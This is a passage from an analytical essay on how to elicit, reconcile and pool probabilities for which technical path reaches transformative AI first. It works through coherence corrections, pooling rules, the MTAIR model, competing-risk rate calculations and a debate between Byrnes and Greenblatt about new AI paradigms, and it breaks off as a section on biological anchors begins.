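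There is less evidence on the first two questions. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes both large gains and persistent limitations, and concludes that the timeline for major risks has changed dramatically. The review opens with a chart of the longest software tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time. Ruthenis complained that performance on trick questions doesn't follow that trend, so success on longer tasks alone wouldn't change his mind.

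*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues against an imminent awakening. AI companies spend heavily on teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, this training would soon be pointless. The argument is weaker if the companies simply want something to sell in the meantime.

### Reconciling two sets of answers

Suppose that a forecaster gives Ruthenis's shares when she sees the four scenarios, but answers 5%, 20% and 15% when someone asks her the three questions. These answers are invented. They imply the following shares:

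- Already Awake: 5%
- Impending Awakening: 95% × 20% = 19%
- Sleepwalking Singularity: 95% × 80% × 15% = 11.4%
- Dead to the World: 95% × 80% × 85% = 64.6%

Each set is coherent by itself, but the two together are not. A bookmaker could charge her $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if Dead to the World happens, then buy it back for $64.60. She would lose $15.40 whatever happened.

The simplest compromise is to average the two sets.

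| Scenario | Direct | From the questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already Awake | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Impending Awakening | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Sleepwalking Singularity | 5% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Dead to the World | 80% | 64.6% | 72.3% |

She could instead average her answers to the questions and then multiply. That gives 5%, 14.5%, 8.4% and 72.1%. The results are almost the same here, but the gap can be larger when the two sets differ more.

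Before averaging anything, she should check that both sets of numbers describe the same events. If she followed Ruthenis and included the weak variants of Sleepwalking Singularity in the 80%, but counted them as a yes to the third question, her 5% and 11.4% needn't conflict, because the weak variants could account for the extra 6.4 points. The average would then not be the probability of either event. Her 10% and 19% for Impending Awakening would still conflict, so she would have to reconsider that question.

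Neither method of asking is clearly better. A list shows all the scenarios at once, while a chain of questions makes her think about one uncertainty at a time. Both methods pull her answers towards an equal split, which is 25% for each scenario on the list and 50% for each question in the chain.

### The nearest coherent set

Averaging is a special case of a more general method. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, start with stated probabilities for any list of events, which may overlap, and look for the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The result depends on how one measures distance.

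The least-squares method minimises the sum of (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is each stated probability and *p* is the corrected one. Another common measure is relative entropy, which in its general form is the sum of

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) − *p* + *q*.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows how least squares and relative entropy adjust the probabilities in a partition. Least squares shifts every probability by the same amount so that the total is 100%. Relative entropy divides every probability by the total. This is legitimate here because the numbers are meant to be probabilities of exclusive paths, unlike the ticks in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

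Hess and Levine also discuss a binary version of relative entropy, which compares the probabilities of each event happening and *not* happening. For a partition, this method multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The table applies the three methods to invented probabilities that total 117%.

| Path | Stated | Least squares | Relative entropy | Binary relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 90% | 82.5% | 76.9% | 83.3% |
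| New paradigm | 25% | 17.5% | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| Brain emulation | 2% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Least squares reduces the probability of brain emulation to zero. Subtracting an equal third of the excess, 5.7 points, would make it negative, so the other two paths lose 7.5 points each instead. According to *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, least squares finds the most likely coherent set if every stated number is a true belief plus random noise of the same size. It seems unlikely that someone's 2% is as noisy as her 90%. For lists with many small entries, a method that preserves ratios or odds usually makes more sense.

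Least squares does guarantee a better score than the original probabilities if a forecaster's penalty is the sum of her squared errors. If language models come first, the stated probabilities above earn a penalty of 0.1² + 0.25² + 0.02² = 0.073, while the least-squares correction earns 0.061. The correction's penalty is also lower by 0.012 if the new paradigm comes first, and by 0.122 if brain emulation does. Hess and Levine describe a more general theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues. For any scoring rule that rewards honesty, there is a matching measure of distance, and the coherent set nearest to the incoherent original by that measure scores better whatever happens.

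The distance has to match the scoring rule. For example, dividing each probability by the total gives a squared penalty of 0.099 if language models win, which is worse than leaving the incoherent numbers unchanged. The guaranteed gain can also be very small. Here it is 0.012, compared with a penalty of 1.37 for the stated probabilities if the new paradigm wins.

A forecaster who trusts some numbers more than others can give them more weight. Hess and Levine show that, for one version of relative entropy, the weights act like numbers of trials, so giving a probability a weight of 30 means treating it as a frequency observed in 30 cases. In the earlier example, a forecaster who trusted her direct shares three times as much as her answers to the questions would get 5%, 12.25%, 6.6% and 76.15%.

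### Does coherence make forecasts more accurate?

The theorem guarantees some improvement, and experiments suggest that the improvement can be large when the original numbers are very incoherent. In one experiment, fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probabilities that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes, using statistics that determined the right answer under a simple assumption. The four probabilities totalled 177% on average for analysts who used a structured technique from their training, and 154% for those who didn't. Least-squares correction reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all fifty corrected answers reduced it to 9.

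But the same correction reduced the error of randomly generated probabilities from 33 points to 21. So much of the gain came from removing the excess, which would have helped even somebody who knew nothing about the tribes.

The same analysts also estimated how likely the detainee was to be friendly or hostile, and these two probabilities added up to roughly 100%. This somewhat supports asking yes-or-no questions one at a time, at least to avoid inflated totals.

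Others have tried giving more weight to people whose answers are more coherent. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed two sets of experiments. In the first, 58 students rated statements on sixty topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. In the second, 2,858 people calculated missing probabilities about two species of turtle, and weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Both figures come from the best of many combinations of group size and weighting formula.

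Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why the weighting works. In the turtle task, the rules of probability determine the correct answer, so people who break the rules must be wrong somewhere. In the moon task, anyone who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 100%, 0% and 100%, and so will be coherent without trying. The weighting worked better when the related questions were far apart, because people who didn't know the answer found it harder to remember what they had said and stay consistent with it.

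Neither reason applies well to paths to transformative AI. Probability theory doesn't determine the answer, and nobody knows it the way people know about Armstrong. People can also be coherent by accident. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but wrong, and the strongest weighting gave them a lot of influence in large groups. Somebody who gave each of Ruthenis's scenarios 25% would also score as perfectly coherent.

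Evidence from real forecasts is more encouraging. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*) used nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. When they corrected the forecasts for coherence, weighting people by two measures of credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than using no weights. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, 2025) say that recent evidence links coherence to accuracy, and developed a questionnaire to measure how well people understand and apply the rules of probability.

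Not all researchers accept the link between coherence and accuracy. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) describe influential theories that say accurate judgments need not be coherent, and acknowledge that these theories have empirical support. Collins and colleagues reply that the early studies that found no consistent link had too few participants and measured coherence and accuracy in incompatible ways. Correcting an impossible total is clearly worthwhile when forecasting paths, but there is little reason to trust one forecaster over another merely because her numbers add up.

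### Asking for ratios

A forecaster can make sure her probabilities add up to 100% by estimating ratios instead of percentages. If she thinks language models are 6 times as likely as a neuro-symbolic system to reach transformative AI first, and twice as likely as a new paradigm, the three paths are in the proportion 6 : 1 : 3. Dividing each number by their sum, 10, gives 60% for language models, 10% for neuro-symbolic systems and 30% for the new paradigm.

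A list of *n* paths needs only *n* − 1 ratios, so any extra ratio is a test of consistency. These answers imply that the new paradigm is 3 times as likely as a neuro-symbolic system. If she says 5 when asked, the three ratios conflict. One way to reconcile them is to take, for each path, the geometric mean of its ratios to every path on the list, including a 1 for itself:

- Language models: ∛(1 × 6 × 2) = 2.29
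- New paradigm: ∛(½ × 5 × 1) = 1.36
- Neuro-symbolic systems: ∛(⅙ × 1 × ⅕) = 0.32

Dividing each by their sum gives 57.7%, 34.2% and 8.1%. This is least squares again, applied to the logarithms of the ratios.

Ratios are especially useful for small probabilities. Ruthenis's numbers make Dead to the World 16 times as likely as Already Awake. Lowering Already Awake by just 2.5 percentage points, from 5% to 2.5%, roughly doubles that ratio. If someone is comfortable with 5% but hesitates at "16 times", the hesitation shows her that she hadn't thought much about the 5%.

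The evidence for this method is mixed. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites recent work that found advantages in deriving probabilities from ratios, but in its own experiment, people were about equally overconfident whether they gave probabilities directly or as ratios. Correcting for incoherence always improved accuracy. The benefit of weighting by coherence varied with how people were asked, and was smaller on questions unrelated to the ones used to set the weights.

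A total of 100% also means less when the probabilities are calculated from ratios, because the arithmetic guarantees it. A forecaster who estimates only the minimum number of ratios needed for the calculation will never discover an inconsistency in her judgments.

### How firm the shares are

Two forecasters can give the same shares with very different confidence. One who has studied the subject for years might keep 60%, 30% and 10% after a surprising result, while another who had just guessed those numbers might change them completely.

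A Dirichlet distribution can record this difference. It is a probability distribution over possible sets of shares, with one positive number, *a*, for each path. The density of a particular set of shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is proportional to

*p*₁^(*a*₁ − 1) × *p*₂^(*a*₂ − 1) × …

The best estimate for each path is its *a* divided by *A*, the sum of all the *a*s. If that estimate is *m*, the standard deviation of the path's share is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*A* + 1)), so for the same *m*, a larger *A* means less uncertainty.

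The less confident forecaster might use 6, 3 and 1 for language models, a new paradigm and neuro-symbolic systems, while the more confident one might use 60, 30 and 10. Both give language models 60%, but the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points for the first forecaster and 5 for the second.

Each of them updates by adding 1 to a path's number whenever she observes a success for that path. Suppose they agree to count major AI milestones, and the next one comes from a new paradigm.

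| Path | Before | After, with 6, 3 and 1 | After, with 60, 30 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 60% | 6/11 = 54.5% | 60/101 = 59.4% |
| New paradigm | 30% | 4/11 = 36.4% | 31/101 = 30.7% |
| Neuro-symbolic systems | 10% | 1/11 = 9.1% | 10/101 = 9.9% |

Carnap's rule for estimating the size of "other" is the same calculation, with λ in place of *A*.

Observations that should count are hard to find. Transformative AI will arrive only once, and past milestones may be weak evidence about which path will lead to it. A forecaster could count a weakly relevant milestone as, say, a tenth of an observation, but that fraction would be a guess.

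A Dirichlet distribution also has only one setting for how firm its probabilities are. It can't represent a forecaster who is very sure that language models should get about 60% but has almost no idea how to divide the other 40%. A chain of questions like Ruthenis's can, because each question gets its own pair of numbers. The forecaster might treat her answer to "Are today's models already generally intelligent?" as worth 100 observations and her answer to "Can they automate their own research?" as worth five.

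### Pooling several people

Combining different people's shares raises some of the same problems. The simplest rule is to average them, which is called linear pooling. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* notes that averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. The survey of existential risk scenarios let people skip scenarios, so its averages didn't have to add up to 100%. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, argues that four ways of pooling opinions don't work when people have considered different propositions.

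Geometric pooling is the main alternative when everyone answers every question. For each path, it multiplies the probabilities given by *n* people and takes the *n*th root of the product. It then divides each result by the sum of the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose Ana gives language models 80% and a new paradigm 20%, while Ben gives them 40% and 60%. The average for language models is 60%. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566 for language models and √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346 for the new paradigm. These add up to 0.912, so we divide each by 0.912 to make the total 100%, which gives language models 62%.

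Now suppose the survey splits the new paradigm into brain-inspired systems and everything else. Ana divides her 20% into 19% and 1%, Ben divides his 60% into 10% and 50%, and neither changes their estimate for language models.

| | Ana | Ben | Average | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 80% | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| Brain-inspired systems | 19% | 10% | 14.5% | 18% |
| Other new paradigms | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 9% |

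The average for language models stays at 60%, but the geometric pool rises from 62% to 73%. Geometric pooling penalizes disagreement, and the split reveals disagreement about which new paradigm might win. When an entry is split, the geometric means of its parts add up to less than the entry's original geometric mean, unless everyone divides it in the same proportions, in which case the total stays the same.

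This is a serious drawback for forecasts of paths, because people who expect a new paradigm often have different ones in mind, while those who expect language models mostly agree on what that means. A geometric pool over a detailed list would therefore favour language models even if most people doubted them. Averaging avoids this because it gives the same answer however finely the list divides the alternatives.

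Averaging also makes sense if we think one of the forecasters has the right model of AI but don't know which. And it prevents one person's 0% from ruling out a path. If Ana gave brain emulation 0% and Ben gave it 10%, the average would be 5%, while the geometric pool would be zero no matter how many others agreed with Ben.

The strongest argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same answer whether people pool their probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben see a result that is twice as likely if language models will win as it is if a new paradigm will. If they update separately, Ana goes from 80% to 88.9% and Ben from 40% to 57.1%, for an average of 73%. If they average first and then update their shared 60%, they get 75%. Geometric pooling gives 76.6% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg similarly argue in *Jeffrey Pooling* that the order in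 which you learn other people's opinions shouldn't matter, since you have the same information at the end.

Averaging can also make features look correlated when no forecaster thinks they are. Suppose Ana gives 80% each to transformers and heavy scaffolding, Ben gives 20% to each, and both think the two features are independent. Ana then gives the combination 64% and Ben gives it 4%, for an average of 34%. But each feature averages 50% separately, so the combination would be 25% if they were independent. A reader of the averaged table would wrongly conclude that both forecasters expect the features to go together. Geometric pooling of the full table gives 25%.

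If people's original numbers are incoherent, the choice of pooling rule affects how to correct them. Pettigrew (2017) proves that averaging before or after a least-squares correction gives the same result. The order also makes no difference for geometric pooling with relative entropy, but it can matter when the methods are mixed. In his example, one expert gives an influenza pandemic 50% and no pandemic 10%, while another gives them 20% and 60%. Dividing each expert's numbers by their total and then averaging with equal weights gives the pandemic 54%. Averaging first and then dividing gives 50%.

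Neither rule fully combines evidence that different people hold separately. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each privately learns something that is four times as likely if language models will win as if they won't. Both move to 80%, and both rules give a pooled forecast of 80%. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, someone who knew both would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and use the same models, so much of their evidence overlaps. When two of them say 80%, the right figure is probably much closer to 80% than to 94%.

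## Which path arrives first: a 2012 probability tree and a later causal model

The forecasters so far mostly stated their shares directly. A forecaster can also calculate the shares by estimating when each path would succeed and seeing which would come first.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a probability tree that begins by splitting on which of five events comes first.

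| Event | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly AI | Superintelligent AI whose goals are bad for people | 52% |
| Doom | Presumably some other catastrophe | 35% |
| Brain emulation | A brain's workings copied in software | 7% |
| Other | Anything else | 5% |
| Friendly AI | Superintelligent AI whose goals are good for people | 1% |

He chose these figures only to show how such a tree works. The word "first" makes the list a partition, as it does for paths to transformative AI. People could build both brain emulations and unfriendly AI this century, but only one event can come first, barring ties.

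Doom belongs on the list because it could prevent the other outcomes. Statisticians call such events competing risks. In medicine, for example, a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. Dividing the other figures by 65% gives their probabilities if some path arrives before doom, which are 82% for AI of either kind, 11% for brain emulation and 8% for "other". These probabilities would be different if doom were impossible. If brain emulation is slow, doom has more time to prevent it, so removing the danger would help emulation more than AI.

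A later branch could matter more than the first one. Muehlhauser imagined a safety-minded private group spending at least $30 billion on brain emulation, then uploading researchers who work out how to build friendly AI before anyone builds unfriendly AI. This future would count as "brain emulation" at the first branch, although friendly AI would determine how it turned out. A commenter also pointed out a mistake in this part of the tree, where the probabilities should add up to 100% separately for the case with the private push and the case without it.

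Another commenter objected that each category contains a huge number of possibilities, and that nobody has a way of finding their total probability. "Unfriendly AI", for example, includes both commercial systems that go wrong and failed attempts at friendly AI, which have different causes. The objection suggests that the 52% figure has little support, and that a better model would start from what engineers would have to build. It doesn't make the numbers incoherent, since people can judge a category without listing its members.

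### More paths, more chances

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that having several possible paths makes it more likely that at least one will lead to superintelligence. The paths he described included AI, brain emulation and biological enhancement of human brains. An obstacle that blocks one might not block the others.

How much this adds depends on whether the paths fail together. Suppose three paths have a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of succeeding this century. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

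1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 66.4%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that human-level intelligence is simply too hard for this century's science, in which case all three fail. Otherwise their chances are 80%, 60% and 40%. Each path still has the same overall chance as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

50% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 47.6%.

The second and third paths add 26 points to the best path's 40% in the first case and fewer than 8 in the second.

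Bostrom's argument is about whether superintelligence arrives, and it leaves open which path arrives first. Adding a path can only lower the probability that each existing path arrives first, unless the new path also advances the existing ones.

### Seven paths and their dates

Muehlhauser thought a more complicated version of his tree would need an influence diagram, a network of variables that affect one another, perhaps built in a program called Analytica. A later team used Analytica to model the main disputes about catastrophic risk from AI. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises their model.

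*Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Daniel Eth, 2021) presents the part of the causal model that covers paths. The target is machines that can, individually or collectively, do or quickly learn almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, so a collection of specialised systems could qualify.

| Path | Computation needed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
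| Evolutionary algorithms | What evolution used to produce human intelligence, reduced by whatever shortcuts engineers find | An environment that selects for intelligence |
| Current deep learning with ordinary improvements | A weighted mix of five estimates, reduced as algorithms improve | Suitable training data |
| Hybrid of statistical and symbolic AI | Deep learning's requirement, multiplied by an adjustment | Symbolic methods and data |
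| Cognitive-science approach | An estimate based on what a human brain uses while growing up | Knowledge of how the mind works |
| Brain emulation or simulation | Depends on how finely the model must copy a brain | Scanning, neuroscience, a body for the simulated brain, and legal and social acceptance |
| Neuromorphic AI | The same estimate as for the cognitive-science approach | Some of the same neuroscience as emulation |
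| Other methods | No separate estimate | An idea that is not on the list |

The model estimates two dates for each path. The first is the hardware date, which is the first year in which a large AI project could buy more computation than the path needs. The model calculates how much the project could buy each year by dividing its likely budget by the price of computing. The second date is when the path's remaining requirements will be in place. The path succeeds at the later of the two dates, and the earliest success among the seven paths is the arrival date.

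Most of these quantities are uncertain, so the model draws random values for them and repeats the calculation many times. In one hypothetical run, deep learning has the hardware it needs in 2031 and the data in 2036, a hybrid is ready in 2041, and brain emulation is ready in 2065. High-level machine intelligence therefore arrives in 2036 through deep learning. In another run, the right data never appears, so the hybrid arrives first, in 2041. If deep learning arrives first in 550 of 1,000 runs, its first-arrival share is 55%.

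The team had not yet done much of the quantitative work when the post appeared, so the post gives no shares to compare with Ruthenis's or the wiki's. Parts of the structure were also underdeveloped, and Daniel Eth asked readers for help with modelling the software for hybrids and for the cognitive-science approach.

For "other methods", the team planned a simple historical estimate. AI research began in about 1956 and had produced roughly six plausible methods in 65 years, which suggests about a 9% chance of a new one each year. The team thought most other ways of counting would give a rate within a factor of two of this, or about 5% to 18%. Not every new method would work, and those that did might need about 20 years to scale up.

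The model also estimates dates in two ways that involve no paths. One compares AI with past technological projects and economic revolutions, and the other extrapolates the progress of automation and of AI's subfields. Runs that use either method produce a date but don't identify which path arrives first.

Taking the earliest of several estimated dates biases the result early. Suppose all seven paths are really 30 years away, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten years. The earliest of the seven estimates will be about 13.5 years too early on average. Taking the later of the estimated dates for two requirements biases the result late, by about 5.6 years on average with errors of the same size. The team noticed both biases and didn't know which was larger.

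Many of the paths share inputs, so the model doesn't treat them as independent. Cheaper computing brings forward the hardware dates of most paths, and several become easier if small improvements in intelligence are easy to make near the human level. If neuromorphic AI is a step on the way to brain emulation, then under the model's assumptions the neuroscience it needs is ready earlier, so emulation would rarely arrive first.

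### The mathematics of coming first

A much simpler model shows how the paths' likely arrival dates determine each path's chance of arriving first. It gives each path a constant rate λ, so that its chance of succeeding in any short period is about λ times the length of the period in years. A rate of 0.15 means a 13.9% chance over a year, since 1 − e^(−0.15) = 0.139.

The chance that a path with rate λ has still not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the paths are independent, the chance that none has succeeded is the product of these terms, e^(−Λ*t*), where Λ is the sum of all the rates. The chance that path *i* then wins in the next short period d*t* is

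λᵢ × e^(−Λ*t*) × d*t*.

Adding this up over all future times gives path *i*'s first-arrival share:

λᵢ / Λ.

Each path's probability of arriving first is therefore proportional to its rate. If language models have a rate of 0.15 per year and all other paths together have 0.03, language models come first with probability 0.15/0.18, or 83%. The average wait for the first arrival is 1/0.18, or 5.6 years.

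In this model, each path's chance of arriving first doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives. Language models have an 83% share whether it arrives next year or in 2060. This is hard to believe, because if people had worked on language models for decades without success, most forecasters would start to suspect that they don't work.

### A path that may be a dead end

Suppose instead that there is a 0.6 probability that language models can reach transformative AI, in which case their rate is 0.15, and a 0.4 probability that they cannot. The other paths together still have a rate of 0.03. These numbers are invented.

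If language models can work, they come first with probability 0.15/0.18. Otherwise they never do. Their overall share is therefore

0.6 × 0.15/0.18 = 50%.

To find the share for the first ten years, calculate the chance that each side wins in that time. For language models it is

0.6 × (0.15/0.18) × (1 − e^(−1.8)) = 41.7%.

The other paths can win in either case, so their chance has two parts:

0.6 × (0.03/0.18) × (1 − e^(−1.8)) + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−0.3)) = 8.3% + 10.4% = 18.7%.

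The probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years sum to 60.4%, and language models account for 41.7/60.4 = 69% of that. The total probability for language models is 50%, which leaves 8.3 points for later years. The other paths have 31.3 points left, so language models account for 8.3/39.6 = 21% of the probability of a later arrival.

The fall comes from what people learn by waiting. Ten years without success is much more likely if language models are a dead end. By then the probability that they can work has dropped from 60% to

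0.6e^(−1.8) / (0.6e^(−1.8) + 0.4e^(−0.3)) = 25%.

Multiplying this by 0.15/0.18 gives the 21% again.

| Deadline | Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Language-model share if it arrives by then | Language-model share if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 41% | 72% | 35% |
| 10 years | 60% | 69% | 21% |
| 20 years | 76% | 64% | 6% |
| 50 years | 91% | 55% | under 0.1% |

As in the earlier table of deadlines, all these figures describe one forecaster's beliefs. A share without a date is incomplete, because someone who hears only "50%" can't recover the 69% or the 21%. The Longterm Wiki's 25–40% for heavy scaffolding has this problem, since readers can't tell from the table whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2080.

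The calculation still assumes that the other paths progress at the same rate whether language models succeed or fail. A debate in 2025 and 2026 about new paradigms gives several reasons to doubt this.

### An undiscovered simple core

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks is mostly one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The algorithm starts out knowing almost nothing, and the instructions for the brain fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution prepared them for. He concludes that an algorithm far better than those behind language models must exist, and that nobody has found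 it.

One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare. But he points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, has stayed unsolved for years despite a million-dollar prize, and that causal inference confused people for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

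The cortex shows that such an algorithm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will discover it or whether language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes believes they never will, but he doesn't argue for that claim in the post. In the model above, his belief amounts to lowering the language models' 0.6 to nearly zero, and nearly all of the new paradigm's share follows from that.

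His guess for the time to arrival is "probably 5 to 25 years". A constant arrival rate λ fits this poorly, because the chance of arrival between years 5 and 25 is then e^(−5λ) − e^(−25λ), which peaks at about 53% when λ is about 0.08. If "probably" means 70%, the rate must start low and rise.

Otherwise, the paths are fairly close to independent in Byrnes's picture. He expects researchers to find the new algorithm by experimenting with small models and publishing papers that few people notice. He thinks training it might take only one gaming graphics card, so it wouldn't need the data centres that companies built for language models. He also expects language models to help with this research only in the way search engines and programming tools do.

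Byrnes thinks that once the new paradigm produces impressive results, it could reach superintelligence within two years, with as little as 0 to 30 person-years of further work. Developers of language models would then have almost no time to respond.

### A new paradigm that builds on the old one

Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast of automated research Ruthenis used, replied in the comments. He has no strong view that language models will scale to superintelligence, so he and Byrnes could agree on the shares of probability. He also gives brain-like AI a probability below one half, even assuming that the first path to arrive is very different from language models.

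Greenblatt objects that people will have weaker versions of the new paradigm before anyone has a complete one, and may combine them with language models. The weaker versions would also need enormous amounts of computation at first. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

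Byrnes and Greenblatt both appeal to game-playing programs. Byrnes compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go and chess. He argues that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Greenblatt answers that Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that going from a skilled player to far above the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. The example is weak evidence for either side because board games, unlike research, have perfect rules and a clear winner.

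Another commenter added that evolution improves things in small steps, so the parts of the brain's algorithm must have been useful one at a time. A reply compared the brain to a modern steam engine, which engineers developed gradually from cruder machines. Someone copying a finished engine piece by piece may still find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place.

If Greenblatt is right, the absence of weak versions of a new paradigm is evidence that one won't win soon. Suppose weak versions always appear at least two years before a new paradigm wins, and none have appeared. The chance that one wins in the next two years is then zero, whereas a constant rate of 0.03 per year would give 5.8%. If Byrnes is right, the absence of weak versions is little evidence, because they might appear only weeks before the paradigm wins.

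Greenblatt's view also undermines the assumption that two paths never arrive together. Engineers have a similar problem with machines in which a single power surge can destroy several parts at once, and they solve it by giving the shared event its own rate. For AI, the shared event would be the success of a system that combines both paradigms. With invented rates, the calculation looks like this:

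| What arrives first | Rate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A language model without the new paradigm | 0.10 | 56% |
| The new paradigm without a language model | 0.02 | 11% |
| A combination of the two | 0.06 | 33% |

The winning system has an 89% chance of including a language model and a 44% chance of including the new paradigm. The probability reported for the new paradigm is 11% if all combinations of the two count as language models, and 44% if they count as the new paradigm.

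### The pace of past discoveries

Scott Alexander's estimate on Astral Codex Ten, described earlier, rests on Lindy's law. If a wait has lasted *t* years, the law implies a yearly rate of 1/(*t* + *s*) after *s* more years, so the rate falls as the wait goes on. It starts at 1/9 (about 0.11) for a breakthrough as big as the language model and 1/16 (about 0.06) for one as big as deep learning. The first figure is close to the MTAIR team's 9% a year, though both rest on a handful of past discoveries chosen with hindsight.

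Alexander thinks the real rate will be higher. Breakthroughs may get harder to find, but the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, and AI systems may soon add to it. AI's contribution to research would also be a reason to doubt that the paths are independent. If researchers use language models to invent the models' replacement, faster progress on one path speeds up the other.

After an invention, somebody still has to turn it into a working system. Alexander expects this to be quick. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent building up computing power, which now exists.

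Byrnes argued separately about this stage with a sceptic who thought a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI within seven years. Byrnes took this to mean a probability below 10%, and suggested starting near 50%. He noted that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to high-level mathematics in about seven years. The sceptic replied that they still weren't AGI, and that even people who expect AGI soon mostly thought it was another two to seven years away, for a total of 9 to 14. The sceptic added that backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, was invented about four decades before its breakthrough in image recognition.

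These views are easy to compare if both stages have constant rates. Suppose researchers invent the new paradigm at a rate of 0.1, and language models, if they work at all, succeed at the same rate of 0.15 as before. For the new paradigm to arrive first, researchers must invent it and then scale it up before language models succeed. The chance that they invent it in time is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.15) = 40%. If they do, and the scale-up rate is *b*, the chance that they also finish scaling it up in time is *b*/(*b* + 0.15). The product of the two is the chance that the new paradigm arrives first.

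| Scale-up time | *b* | New paradigm's share, if language models work | Median wait, if language models are a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year on average, roughly Alexander's view | 1 | 35% | 8 years |
| 50% chance within seven years, Byrnes's starting point | 0.099 | 16% | 17 years |
| 10% chance within seven years, the most that Byrnes's reading of the sceptic allows | 0.015 | 4% | 57 years |

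If language models are a dead end, the new paradigm arrives first in every row, because this version of the model includes no other paths. With a 40% chance of a dead end, the new paradigm's overall share would be 61%, 50% or 42%. The disagreement about scaling up changes these shares by less than 20 percentage points, while the median wait in the dead-end case varies by a factor of seven.

Alexander's strongest argument against independence is his earlier point that laboratories won't risk a rival approach while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, then progress at the old rate. The other paths would then advance quickly if language models fail and slowly otherwise.

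The earlier example can represent this. Language models still have a 60% chance of working at a rate of 0.15, but the other paths now have a rate of 0.01 if language models work and 0.15 if they are a dead end. For simplicity, this version ignores the time the laboratories need to notice the stall.

| | Other paths at 0.03 in both cases | Other paths at 0.01 or 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI within ten years | 60% | 79% |
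| Language-model share overall | 50% | 56% |
| Share if it arrives within ten years | 69% | 57% |
| Share if it arrives later | 21% | 54% |

The share now hardly depends on the date. It is also little help in predicting timing, because a forecaster who learned that language models were a dead end would expect almost the same wait as before. This is why Alexander thinks extrapolating from language models may give roughly the right date even if they never reach AGI.

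It works only if a good replacement is ready when progress stalls. The laboratories may have plenty of proposals, but Byrnes's simple core might not be among them. Laboratories that spent years avoiding rival approaches would have done little to develop one. If they took ten years to find a replacement, the language-model share would again depend heavily on the date.

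## The biological anchors report: weights on competing hypotheses and the dates they imply

In the MTAIR model, how much computation a path needs helps determine when it succeeds, and for most paths that amount is very uncertain. A 2020 report built a forecast around this uncertainty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when human-level AI would arrive. Her answer, a draft of more than 200 pages, models a single path, the training of one very large model, and sets out competing hypotheses about how much computation the training would take.

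The target is a model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies of it were run. Cotra reasoned that the human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that "trained" the brain should give some idea of how much is needed to train a machine. But people can reasonably disagree about what counts as the brain's training, which might be one childhood or all of evolution since the first neurons.

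### Six hypotheses and a remainder

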